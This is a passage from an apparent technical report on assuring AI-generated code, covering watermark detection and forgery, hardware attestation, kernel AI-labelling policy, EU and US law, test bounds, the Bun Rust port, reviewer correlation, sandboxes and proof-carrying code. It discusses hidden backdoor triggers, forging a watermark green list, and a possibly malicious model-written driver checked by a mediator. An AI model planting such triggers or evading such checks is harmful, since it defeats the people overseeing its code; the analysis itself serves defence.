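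Fahad and colleagues tested the method on short Python exercises with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. In most configurations it detected more than 90% of the watermarked programs, with a false-positive rate of 1% to 5%. The watermarked code still worked in about 90% of cases. In a large project, even these rates would produce many false positives. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 patches have the watermark. A detector that finds 90% of them, with a 5% false-positive rate, would correctly flag 900 patches and wrongly flag 450, so a third of the flagged patches would not have the watermark. With a 1% false-positive rate, one in eleven would not.

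The watermark is also easier to forge than Fahad and colleagues suggest. They calculate that recovering the secret key would take about 2¹²⁸ operations, but a forger needs only the green list. The method draws that list from the 10 to 12 most common first letters, and 12 letters have only 4,096 subsets. A forger could probably guess the list from a few watermarked files and then write malicious code that appears to come from the model. Anyone who wants to hide their use of a model can also leave out the special prompt.

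Without a watermark, a detector has to rely on style, such as how the author names variables, writes comments and nests loops. A user can ask a model to write in a different style, and the model's next version may write differently anyway. The detector may also flag careful programmers whose code looks like the code that models learned from.

### Proof that a particular model produced the code

The developer of an open-weight model can sign the digest of its weights file, as with any other artifact. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose adding signed statements about the training data, training code and security scans. An automatic gate would check these before the model entered a trusted system, then admit the model, block it or hold it for a person to examine. They have not yet tested the gate, and they acknowledge that checking the file's integrity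 cannot rule out a backdoor in the model.

Signed weights identify the model but not its output. Write W for the weights, x for the prompt, r for the random numbers used to pick tokens and y for the code. The claim to prove is

y = M(W, x, r),

where M is the program that runs the model. The provider can back this claim with secure hardware. The processor computes H(W) as the model loads into protected memory, and a key built in by the manufacturer signs a statement that includes this digest. When the model has finished, the protected program signs H(x) and H(y). The company checks these signatures, compares H(W) with the digest that the model's developer published, and compares H(y) with the digest of the code it received.

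The company then relies on the chip manufacturer and on the physical security of the data center. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such signing keys from Intel and AMD processors. It requires physical access to the server and equipment that costs less than $1,000. The hardware is meant to prove the honesty of whoever runs the model, but that party has physical access to the server.

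A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't require trusted hardware. The provider publishes a digest of the model's weights, expresses the model's arithmetic as a large system of equations and computes a short proof that the equations hold. The company can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the computation. But generating the proof is slow. The 2024 paper "zkLLM" reports times of up to 15 minutes for a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. A coding agent may call a much larger model hundreds of times in one session.

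Either kind of proof also stops matching the code if the developer changes a single character. A valid proof can still mislead, because an attacker can ask a model to repeat a malicious file word for word. The proof then correctly shows that the model produced the file, and only someone who reads the prompt will find out that the attacker supplied it.

### What a correct record is good for

One use for an authorship record is recall, which means finding code written by a model later found to be faulty. If a provider announces that one version of its model often mishandles files with a wrong length in the header, a company that has recorded the model version for each file can find the affected code and check it first. The kernel project gave up this option when it replaced the model's name with "LLM". Brauner's claim that the name added little may be right for reviewing a single patch, but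 it is less convincing when someone has to find thousands of old ones. Recall also depends on nearly everyone keeping records. If models helped with half of the changes to Linux 7.3, an investigator using the labels would find only one in five of them.

Records can also help an auditor find out, months after a release, which instructions the agent had and who approved its work. They matter for licensing too, because a model may reproduce code whose license forbids the intended use. The US Copyright Office holds that copyright does not protect material generated entirely by AI, so a firm may need to show which parts of a program its employees wrote.

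Kroah-Hartman meant the label to help reviewers decide how to review a patch. They could look harder for mistakes that models often make, such as writing code that allows forged log entries, which almost every model did in tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues. This works only if reviewers don't become less careful when a label is missing. As IlSoftware.it points out, a label does not show that a change is correct or safe, and a missing label guarantees nothing either. The same is true of a signed record or a proof of inference.

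### Sign-off in the Linux kernel

Linux contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to each patch to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. The Linux kernel document *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line, because only a human can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that its license is compatible, sign off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An assistant that finds a bug must also write a fix, except in rare cases, but must never send anything itself. Levin's change concerns the "Assisted-by" label, so the sign-off rules remain.

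A second document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, asks contributors to explain which tools they used, which parts of the patch are affected and how they tested it. If a few prompts generated most of the code, they should include the prompts. The guidelines apply when a tool created a meaningful amount of the content, even if a person cleaned it up afterwards, but they don't cover spelling corrections or automatic completion. Maintainers may ask for more tests, give the patch lower priority than those written by people or reject it outright. Contributors must be able to defend everything they submit.

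These rules make someone answerable to the other developers but give users little to rely on in court. The kernel's license, the GNU General Public License version 2, disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows. A developer who signs off on a bad patch may lose the maintainers' trust but will rarely owe anyone money. The rules also depend on a person being able to review everything an agent writes.

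### Projects that refuse AI-generated code

Some projects have decided that sign-off is not enough. Since 2024, NetBSD, another free operating system, has presumed that code from a language model is "tainted", meaning its copyright status is doubtful. Developers need written approval from the core team before they commit such code. QEMU, a program that emulates computers, uses the same certificate of origin as Linux. Unlike Linux, the project announced in June 2025 that it would decline AI-generated contributions, because contributors could not credibly certify where the code came from. System76 has banned AI-generated content from COSMIC, its desktop software, according to *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

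Other projects accept such code on conditions. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) reports that the developers of Mesa, a graphics library, require contributors to understand any generated code they submit. LWN describes a proposed resolution, apparently for Debian, under which contributors would label AI-generated work and vouch for its technical merit, security and license.

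A ban has the same weakness as a label, because the project usually has to take the contributor's word. A ban does let maintainers reject obvious cases without arguing about the quality of the code, which saves them scarce time. But a company that chooses NetBSD because of its policy still can't be sure the system contains no AI-generated code.

### Duties under European law

Two EU laws place responsibility on whoever puts software on the market, and neither makes an exception for code that a model wrote.

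The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. If the company sells its invoicing program there, it counts as the manufacturer. It must exercise due diligence over components from others, including free ones such as the parsing library, so that they do not compromise the program's security. It must also keep an SBOM that lists at least the direct dependencies, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period of normally at least five years. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, and breaching the main ones can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

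The duty to report took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must now send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Organizations that support open-source projects without selling them have lighter duties. According to the European Commission's FAQ, which Kroah-Hartman cites, developers in his position need not start reporting until December 2027. Volunteers who write a library outside any commercial activity are not manufacturers under the regulation. If a model wrote part of that library, the company that builds the library into a product has to deal with the consequences.

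The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Records of how a program was written and tested could therefore help either side. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

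The directive would not help a business that lost money because the parser misread an invoice. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. They may also be unable to claim against the provider of the model that wrote the faulty code, because the directive's preamble excludes "the mere source code of software" from its definition of a product, and a coding model normally supplies source code. The firm that sold the finished program remains liable in any case.

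### The US federal position

The US government has moved away from the uniform requirement it set for its software suppliers in September 2022. Memorandum M-22-18 from the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to use only software whose producer had attested to following NIST's guidance on secure development. The standard form included a promise to keep provenance records for the producer's own code and for third-party components, as far as feasible. It did not require producers to say whether a model had written the code.

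On 23 January 2026 the same office withdrew that requirement in memorandum M-26-05. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs based on its own risk assessment, and may still ask for the old form or an SBOM. A supplier whose code comes largely from a model may therefore face detailed questions from one agency and none from another. No general federal rule requires producers to have verifiable proof of authorship and build integrity to sell software to the US government, although Fahad and colleagues write that they need it.

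## Testing, review and confinement of unproved code

The company can test version 2.4 of the parsing library, have someone read it, and restrict what it can do while it runs. None of this requires trusting whoever wrote that version or proving the whole program correct.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose the parser fails on a fraction p of the invoices that customers upload. If the company tests it on n of these invoices, picked at random, the chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see how high p could be despite a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

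(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

A company whose invoice parser passes 3,000 tests without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the parser fails on at most 0.1% of invoices, because a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that result. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. If the company processes 10,000 invoices a day, it could still see ten failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, it would need three million tests without a failure.

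The rule holds only if the test invoices are a fair sample of those the parser will receive in use. A clean run on last year's invoices gives no such bound for a new customer whose software writes dates differently. The company also needs fresh invoices for the final test, because a clean run is certain in advance if the developers have already corrected the code until it passed on the same invoices.

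The bound can be true and still be useless against a hidden trigger. Suppose version 2.4 copies the company's data to an attacker whenever an eight-byte reference number in the invoice has one particular value. There are 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The chance that 3,000 random tests include the right one is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶, and trying every value at a billion per second would take about 585 years. The failure rate on ordinary invoices is far below 0.1%, but an attacker who knows the number can cause the failure at will.

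A tool that records which lines of code the tests execute might expose the malicious lines, because no test reaches them. In a large program, the tests would also miss many harmless lines, such as those that handle rare errors. The attacker can also store only a digest of the trigger, so that a reviewer who finds the check still can't tell which number activates the malicious code.

### The Bun port

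In May 2026 the developers of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, accepted about a million lines of model-written code largely because it passed their tests. Bun had consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used Claude to translate it in 11 days into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and has an interest in the result.

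Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. Sumner also read a lot of the code side by side with the original, though one person could hardly read a million lines in that time. He merged the new version once Bun's existing test suite passed on all six platforms. On one version of Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks. He verified that the tests were running, and reports that none were skipped or deleted.

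This was better evidence than a test suite usually provides for new code, because the tests already existed and the old program showed the correct behavior. When a model writes both a parser and its tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding. But Claude had corrected the port until it passed, and Bun's developers had chosen the tests instead of drawing them at random from real use. The rule of three therefore doesn't apply, however many tests there were.

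By 8 July the team had fixed all 19 known regressions, things that had worked in the old version but failed in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked the program's state also added a file to a list. Zig runs such a line in every build, but Rust omits the equivalent from the build that users receive, so automatic page reloading broke for some users while still working in the developers' debug builds. In another case, Claude had left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed.

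The move to Rust also left memory errors that the tests had not revealed. Rust's compiler suspends some of its checks inside blocks that the programmer marks "unsafe", and code outside those blocks should not be able to corrupt memory. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes a GitHub issue, public within two days of the merge, about a supposedly safe function that could leave a reference to memory no longer in use. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), itself AI-generated, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks a week after the merge. Its first recommendation was to fix the safe functions that were "wrong today".

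After the merge, the team also completed 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing Bun's parsers, running them continuously on automatically generated inputs. A hundred billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes, though some of those bugs may be older than the port. The first stable release came on 20 August, according to Bun (2026). By then, Claude Code had been using the Rust version for two months. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code.

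On the whole, the port seems to have improved Bun. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. Prisma, an outside company, had found that Bun's database connections could hang forever after a paused program resumed, but they did not hang in its tests of the Rust version. Nineteen regressions in a million lines is also a small number. But that number includes only the regressions somebody noticed, and a flaw that only an attacker would look for could remain in the code for years.

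### How much code people still review

Many organizations rely on a second developer to read each change before it enters the codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this practice at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

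The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
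| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People were reviewing a smaller share of all pull requests, whether or not AI wrote the code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labeled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to get through it.

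The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality didn't collapse. But a developer reverses a change only after someone notices a problem, and a security flaw may cause no visible problem until somebody exploits it. He and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that quality declined. They also studied a single company with unlimited AI budgets, where the pressure on reviewers was probably greater than usual.

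Findings on how often people review AI-assisted code in open-source projects are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. Another person had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. In the sample from *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people had written with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little previous involvement in the code got theirs approved faster than core members did.

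### How well reviewers find flaws

A review helps only if the reviewer can see the problem, and people often can't. In an experiment that Larissa Braz and colleagues published in 2021, 146 developers reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. Sixty of them did not find the flaw even after a warning that it was there.

Automated systems have done well on flaws that people planted for them. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, the finalists' systems together found 54 planted vulnerabilities, more than three-quarters of the total, and fixed 43. The systems combined language models with fuzzing and other tools. Because these figures combine all the teams' results, they overstate how well each system did.

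In the Bun port, one of the reviewing copies of Claude caught a real mistake, code that released memory while another library was still using it. The code compiled and looked plausible, and many human reviewers would have missed the problem. But by Sumner's account two AI reviewers had examined every line, so the 19 regressions got past them as well as the tests. Sumner doesn't report how many faults the reviewers caught, so the share they missed is unknown. He et al. observe that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers, and the company has no dependable figure for how many flaws one would miss in its parser.

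### Why AI reviewers are not independent witnesses

Adding more reviewers can make up for an unreliable one if their errors are independent. Three such reviewers who each miss 20% of flaws will all miss the same flaw only 0.8% of the time.

Now suppose that 10% of flaws are of a kind that every reviewer misses, and that each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, but the share that all three miss is

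0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%.

Adding more reviewers cannot bring this below 10%. Testing any one reviewer would not reveal the difference, because the miss rate is 20% in both cases.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence on human programmers, in the experiment that Wheeler discusses. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification, which described how to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million test cases. Each program was correct more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, so students who had worked separately went wrong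 in the same places.

Language models show the same pattern. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so replacing weak reviewers with strong ones may not make the reviewers more independent.

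The results from Wu and colleagues allow a similar comparison for programming, which those questions did not cover. If the six models had succeeded independently, about 76% of the tasks would have been solved securely by at least one model. The actual figure was 44%, so the models tended to fail on the same tasks.

The two reviewers in the Bun port were copies of the same model that had written the code. Sumner gave them only the change and none of the writer's reasoning, so that they would not just accept its justification. This can help them catch an error in the writer's reasoning, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. The regressions in code that looks the same in Zig and Rust are mistakes that a writer and reviewer could easily share, though they don't prove that this happened. The problem is worse if the author is malicious, because a misleading comment that deceives one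 copy of a model will probably deceive another.

A second AI reviewer is still worth adding when it costs little, and one from a different AI developer is probably better than another copy. But the company would gain more from a check that fails for different reasons. A fuzzer can crash a parser whose code every reviewer found convincing, and an employee who knows the customers may notice a missing currency that a fuzzer would not detect.

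### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

The company can also assume that everyone will miss some flaws, and limit the damage those flaws can do. The parser currently has the same access as the invoicing program, but the company could run the parser in a sandbox, an environment that gives a program access to only some of the computer's resources.

The invoicing program would start the parser as a separate process, send it the bytes of one invoice and read back the amounts and dates. A process must send a request to the operating system's kernel to open a file or contact another computer. On Linux, a filter called seccomp can refuse every type of request that isn't on a short list. Limits on memory and running time prevent a malformed invoice from freezing the server. These protections are the same whether the parser's author was careless, malicious or an AI model. If someone had hidden a trigger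 in version 2.4, it could still go off, but the parser couldn't open the company's other files or send them anywhere.

The parser must still read invoices and return results, and it can misuse both permissions. It could report the wrong account number. It could keep one customer's data and insert it into another customer's result, unless the company starts a new process for each invoice. It could also return output designed to exploit a flaw in the invoicing program, so that program should treat the results as untrusted. The kernel and the filter also become part of the trusted computing base, since a flaw in either may let the parser escape.

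A sandbox is less useful for a program that needs broad permissions to do its job. A backup program, for example, has to read every file and send the contents to another computer, and the same permissions would let it steal the data.

### Checking each effect before it happens

A permission settles whether a program may write to a disk at all, but not whether it is writing the right data in the right place. Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, propose checking this for every single write. They consider device drivers, the programs that turn an operating system's requests into commands for hardware, and assume that a model writes them and may be working for an attacker. They compare the available checks by when they take place and what they establish:

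| | Is this action permitted? | Is this the action the specification requires? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the code runs | Lists of allowed operations | Formal proof, tests against the specification |
| At each action | Sandboxes, safety monitors | The proposed mediator |

The mediator is a fixed, handwritten program between the driver and the device. Suppose the kernel wants to write eight blocks of data from a memory area B to a disk, starting at block 100:

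1. The mediator keeps a copy of the request and passes it to the driver.
2. The driver asks which slots in the disk's queue are free. The mediator answers and includes a token that the driver can't forge and can use only once.
3. The driver proposes a command and returns the token. It has no means of sending the command to the disk itself.
4. The mediator compares the proposal with the original request. The address, the length and the memory area must all match, and the driver may choose only among the free slots.
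5. If everything matches, the mediator sends the command, reads the disk's actual response and reports the result to the kernel.

If the request was to write to block 100 and the driver proposes block 200, the mediator rejects the command. A sandbox would have allowed it, since the driver has permission to write to the disk and block 200 is a valid address. The hardware that controls which memory a device can reach would also have allowed it, because the data came from the right area of memory. The mediator has to check the command before the disk executes it, because nobody can recover the old contents of block 200 once the disk has overwritten them.

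Hu and colleagues say that such a system should guarantee that the actions carried out so far are always the beginning of a sequence the specification allows. A driver that stops working satisfies this, so the guarantee does not cover availability. A malicious driver can also make the worst permitted choice every time or leak information through the timing of its proposals. The guarantee also depends on a correct mediator that cannot be bypassed and on a correct specification, because the mediator will enforce any errors in it.

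The method also works only under six conditions, which Hu and colleagues list. The mediator must be able to identify which operation an action belongs to, have all the information that determines the correct action, and group the actions of operations that run at the same time. Every action must also pass through the mediator, the specification must list every response the device can give, and the driver must explicitly request that data survive a crash. A disk command meets the first condition because it specifies whether it is a read or a write. A file system's individual block writes do not, because the same write could be part of creating or deleting a folder. To distinguish the two, the mediator would have to duplicate much of the file system.

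Hu and colleagues have not built the system, and they leave open how large the mediator would be and how much it would slow the device. The mediator approves commands one at a time, which could seriously limit a fast disk. They don't claim that their design requires less trusted code than a formal proof would. Its advantage is that the mediator stays the same when a model rewrites the driver, whereas a proof about the old driver does not cover the new one. This matters most to companies that often have a model generate new versions.

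The invoice parser is well suited to a sandbox but not to this kind of mediator. The kernel's request already contains the right disk address, so the mediator only has to compare two numbers. The right total for an invoice is somewhere in the uploaded file, and a mediator that could always find it would be another parser. The company can still run simpler checks on the output, such as whether the individual items add up to the total, but a parser that left out an item and reduced the total to match would pass.

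## Proof-carrying code

A sandbox has to restrict the parser on every run because the company doesn't know what the code will do. With a proof that the parser never reads outside the invoice it received, the company could run it inside the invoicing program at full speed, without guarding against such reads. In 1996 Necula and Peter Lee, both of Carnegie Mellon University, developed a way to deliver such proofs and called it proof-carrying code.

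In Necula's fuller account of 1997, the method works as follows:

1. **Policy.** The consumer publishes a safety policy. It contains rules for working out what must be true for a program to be safe, the logical rules that a proof may use, and a precondition, which describes the registers and memory at the moment the consumer starts the code.
2. **Certification.** The producer compiles the program, works out its verification condition and proves it. The verification condition is a logical statement that, if true, guarantees that this program obeys the policy.
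3. **Validation.** The consumer works out the verification condition again from the machine code it received, and checks that the proof proves exactly that statement.
4. **Execution.** If the check succeeds, the consumer can run the code as often as it likes without further checks.

The consumer must independently work out the condition to be proved, because a dishonest producer could otherwise send a valid proof of something irrelevant, such as 1 = 1. The consumer doesn't need the source code or any information about the compiler.

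### A loop that adds up numbers

Suppose one routine in the parser adds up the numbers in a buffer, a reserved area of memory. For simplicity, each address holds one number. The buffer runs from address b up to, but not including, address e. When the routine starts, register r1 contains b, r2 contains e and r3 contains 0.

| Line | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 1 | If r1 = r2, go to line 6 |
| 2 | Load r4 from address r1 |
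| 3 | r3 := r3 + r4 |
| 4 | r1 := r1 + 1 |
| 5 | Go to line 1 |
| 6 | Return |

The policy lets the program read an address a only if b ≤ a < e. The precondition is r1 = b, r2 = e and b ≤ e.

The condition generator, the program that works out the verification condition, starts at the end and moves backward. Let Q be what must be true after an instruction. The following rules, simplified from Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give what must be true before it:

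| Instruction | What must be true before it |
|---|---|
| x := y + z | Q, with y + z in place of x |
| Load x from address y | b ≤ y < e, and Q with mem(y), the number at address y, in place of x |
| If x = y, go to L | If x = y, the condition at L. If x ≠ y, the condition at the next line |
| Return | Nothing, unless the policy also has requirements for the final state |

For example, if r1 ≤ e must be true after the program adds 1 to r1, then r1 + 1 ≤ e must be true before the addition. Only the load rule adds a safety requirement of its own.

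Moving backward around a loop would never end, so the producer also supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches line 1. Here it is

b ≤ r1 ≤ e and r2 = e.

The invariant must be true again after line 5. From there the generator gets:

| Before line | Condition |
|---|---|
| 5 | b ≤ r1 ≤ e and r2 = e |
| 4 | b ≤ r1 + 1 ≤ e and r2 = e |
| 3 | The same, since the condition does not mention r3 |
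| 2 | b ≤ r1 < e, and b ≤ r1 + 1 ≤ e, and r2 = e |
| 1 | If r1 ≠ r2, then everything in the condition for line 2 |

The verification condition for the whole routine is that, for all values of the registers and memory, the precondition implies the invariant, and the invariant implies the condition for line 1.

Both parts are easy to prove. At the start, r1 = b and r2 = e, so the invariant becomes b ≤ b ≤ e and e = e, which is true. Inside the loop, the invariant gives r1 ≤ e and r2 = e. If r1 ≠ r2, then r1 < e, so the load is safe. Because these are whole numbers, r1 + 1 ≤ e, which restores the invariant. A proof for a real processor must also rule out r1 + 1 wrapping around to 0, as a 64-bit register does after 2⁶⁴ − 1. It cannot wrap here because r1 < e and e fits in a register.

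Suppose the programmer swapped lines 1 and 2, so that the program loads a number before it tests whether it has finished. On its last round it would read address e, just past the buffer. The condition at the start of the loop now includes b ≤ r1 < e without the qualifier "if r1 ≠ r2", but the invariant gives only r1 ≤ e, so the proof fails when r1 = e. Strengthening the invariant to r1 < e doesn't help, because line 4 would then require r1 + 1 < e, which doesn't follow. No invariant will work, because this program makes a forbidden read and Necula proved that a program with a valid proof never does.

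A more realistic mistake would be to calculate the end of the buffer from a length in the invoice's header. The precondition contains no information about that number, so the producer cannot prove r2 = e. If the producer adds a test that rejects any file whose header disagrees with the true length, the proof succeeds. Producers may also add tests just to make a proof easier, though these slow the program somewhat.

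### What happens if someone alters the package

An attacker who intercepts the package can change the code, the proof or both. Necula and Lee point out that changing the code will usually change its verification condition, so the old proof no longer applies. A changed proof will usually be invalid or prove the wrong statement. If the attacker produces new code with a valid proof of its verification condition, the consumer will accept it, but that code also obeys the policy. The consumer therefore doesn't need a signature to be sure that the code is safe.

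"Safe" here means only that the code obeys the policy. If the attacker changes line 3 to r3 := r3 − r4, the verification condition stays the same because r3 does not appear in the conditions. The original proof still passes, but every total is wrong. The attacker could also delete line 4 and write a new proof. The program would then read the same address in the buffer forever. Necula's theorem covers what a program reads and the state in which it finishes, if it finishes.

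### The packet-filter experiments

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network packets an application receives. The kernel runs the filter on every packet, so the filter has to be fast, and a faulty one could corrupt the kernel. Their policy allowed a filter to read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forward, which guarantees that it finishes. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, the readable form of machine code:

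| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The theorem prover, which Necula and Lee called "admittedly a toy", found each proof in 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no help. Sometimes a person had to give it a fact about arithmetic, for example that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0.

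Necula and Lee then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The proved filters were about ten times as fast as equivalents for the BSD Packet Filter, an interpreter that checks every memory access as the filter runs. According to Necula, they were also twice as fast as filters in Modula-3, a language with built-in memory checks. Part of both gains came from writing the filters by hand in assembly. The fairest comparison is with the same assembly code with a check inserted at each memory access, a technique called software fault isolation. The proved filters were about 25% faster, even though the inserted checks enforced a looser rule that let a filter read past the end of a short packet.

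Checking the proof takes time at the start, but the code then runs faster. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking after 1,200 packets when compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 when compared with code that has inserted checks. At the network's rate of about 1,000 packets a second, that is about 1.2 seconds and 28 seconds.

None of the four filters has a loop, but Necula and Lee also certified a routine that does, a 39-instruction checksum that ran twice as fast as the kernel's C version. Checking its proof took 3.6 milliseconds, but they had to write the loop invariant by hand.

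### What the consumer still has to trust

The guarantee depends on four things besides the proof:

- **The policy.** A policy may omit something the consumer cares about, or include a false axiom from which a producer can prove anything. Necula wrote that he had chosen his rules for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more as he needed them. A later version for Java had about 150 proof rules. The consumer must also make the precondition true each time it calls the code. If the invoicing program passes the wrong end address, the proof no longer protects it.
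- **The condition generator.** Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, gives its size in one commercial system as 23,000 lines of C. A bug there can produce the wrong condition, and the consumer would then accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.
- **The proof checker.** Necula and Lee's took up about five pages of C.
- **The model of the machine.** Their model leaves out caches, timing and interrupts, so a proof based on it cannot rule out that a program leaks data through how long it takes. It also assumes that the hardware works. In 2003 Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel heated a computer's memory with a lamp until it made errors, and a Java program that had passed every check used them to take control of the Java system.

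Appel did without the generator because of its size. He described each machine instruction in logic as a relation between the machine's state before and after it. An instruction that breaks the policy has no state after it, so a program is safe if every state it reaches has a next state. The producer must prove everything else from basic logic and arithmetic, including any backward rules like those in the example.

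*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) reduced the trusted code to fewer than 2,700 lines this way. An earlier proof-carrying system for Java needed 36,000 lines, and ordinary Java systems needed between 50,000 and 200,000. The paper cites a finding of about one security bug per 3,000 lines in the first web browsers that ran Java. At that rate, 36,000 lines would contain about 12 such bugs and 2,700 lines about one, though the small checker had presumably been examined more carefully than a browser.

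Of those 2,700 lines, 1,865 only state the theorem to be proved, and most of these describe the Sparc processor. If that description contained a mistake, the proofs would be about a processor that differs from the real one, so somebody has to compare the description with the manual.

A smaller trusted base also means more work for the producer. Necula later defended his larger verifier, arguing that it required less work from producers and had worked for very large programs. Appel's project, described in Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, took from 1999 to 2005 to get all its parts working together. It produced a compiler from one language, Standard ML, to one processor, with proofs of memory safety.

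### Why few producers send proofs

*Open Problems with Certifying Compilation* (Morrisett, 2005) observes that proof-carrying code leaves the hardest problem, constructing the proof, to the producer. A certifying compiler solves part of this problem by transforming source code and its proof together, so that the resulting machine code has its own proof. The compiler can create the initial proof of memory safety automatically if the source language already enforces memory safety. But most of the code that needed to be trustworthy was in C or C++, which don't enforce it. Developers who could switch to a safe language got much of the benefit without sending proofs with their code.

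Policies beyond memory safety need proofs that a compiler can't generate from types alone. Somebody has to write the policy, and then somebody has to find loop invariants strong enough to prove that the code satisfies it. Finding invariants was the main obstacle to automation in 1996, and it is part of the work that AI models may now make easier.

Proofs can also become very long. The simple backward rules copy the remaining condition at every branch, so a program with 30 tests in a row can produce 2³⁰ copies, or about a billion. The producer can prevent this by stating an invariant partway through, which divides the proof into smaller pieces. Consumers would have to agree on a common logic, since a proof written for one checker won't work in another with different rules.

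For most consumers the benefit was probably too small to justify the effort. A 25% gain over inserted checks matters in a kernel that handles every packet on a network, but a company that processes 10,000 invoices a day can easily tolerate the overhead of a sandbox.

### Bytecode verification

A simpler form of the method became common in Java. Java compilers produce bytecode, which consists of instructions for an imaginary machine, and a program on each real computer carries them out. Before running bytecode from an untrusted source, the computer checks that the bytecode uses every value according to its type. For instance, bytecode may not treat a number it has calculated as the address of an object, because it could then reach any part of memory.

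Java bytecode carries type declarations that make the verifier's check easier. For this reason, Necula considers the Java and Microsoft .NET verifiers to be related to proof-carrying code. Sun's version of Java for small devices came closer still, because it required the code to include loop invariants. For example, where several paths through the program meet, the compiler might record that one variable holds an integer and another an invoice object. The verifier then checks that every path to that point agrees with the record, and needs only one pass through the code. Standard Java later adopted similar records.

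A false record doesn't help an attacker, because the verifier rejects code that disagrees with it. But the types are too simple to express that an index is within an array's bounds, so Java checks bounds while the program runs. The consumer also has to trust the verifier and the large system that translates and runs the bytecode.

Modern Linux checks packet filters before running them, as Necula and Lee proposed, but normally without a proof from the producer. The kernel's verifier analyzes the program instead, which is easier for producers but puts complicated software inside the kernel. Like other automatic checkers, the verifier also rejects some safe programs.

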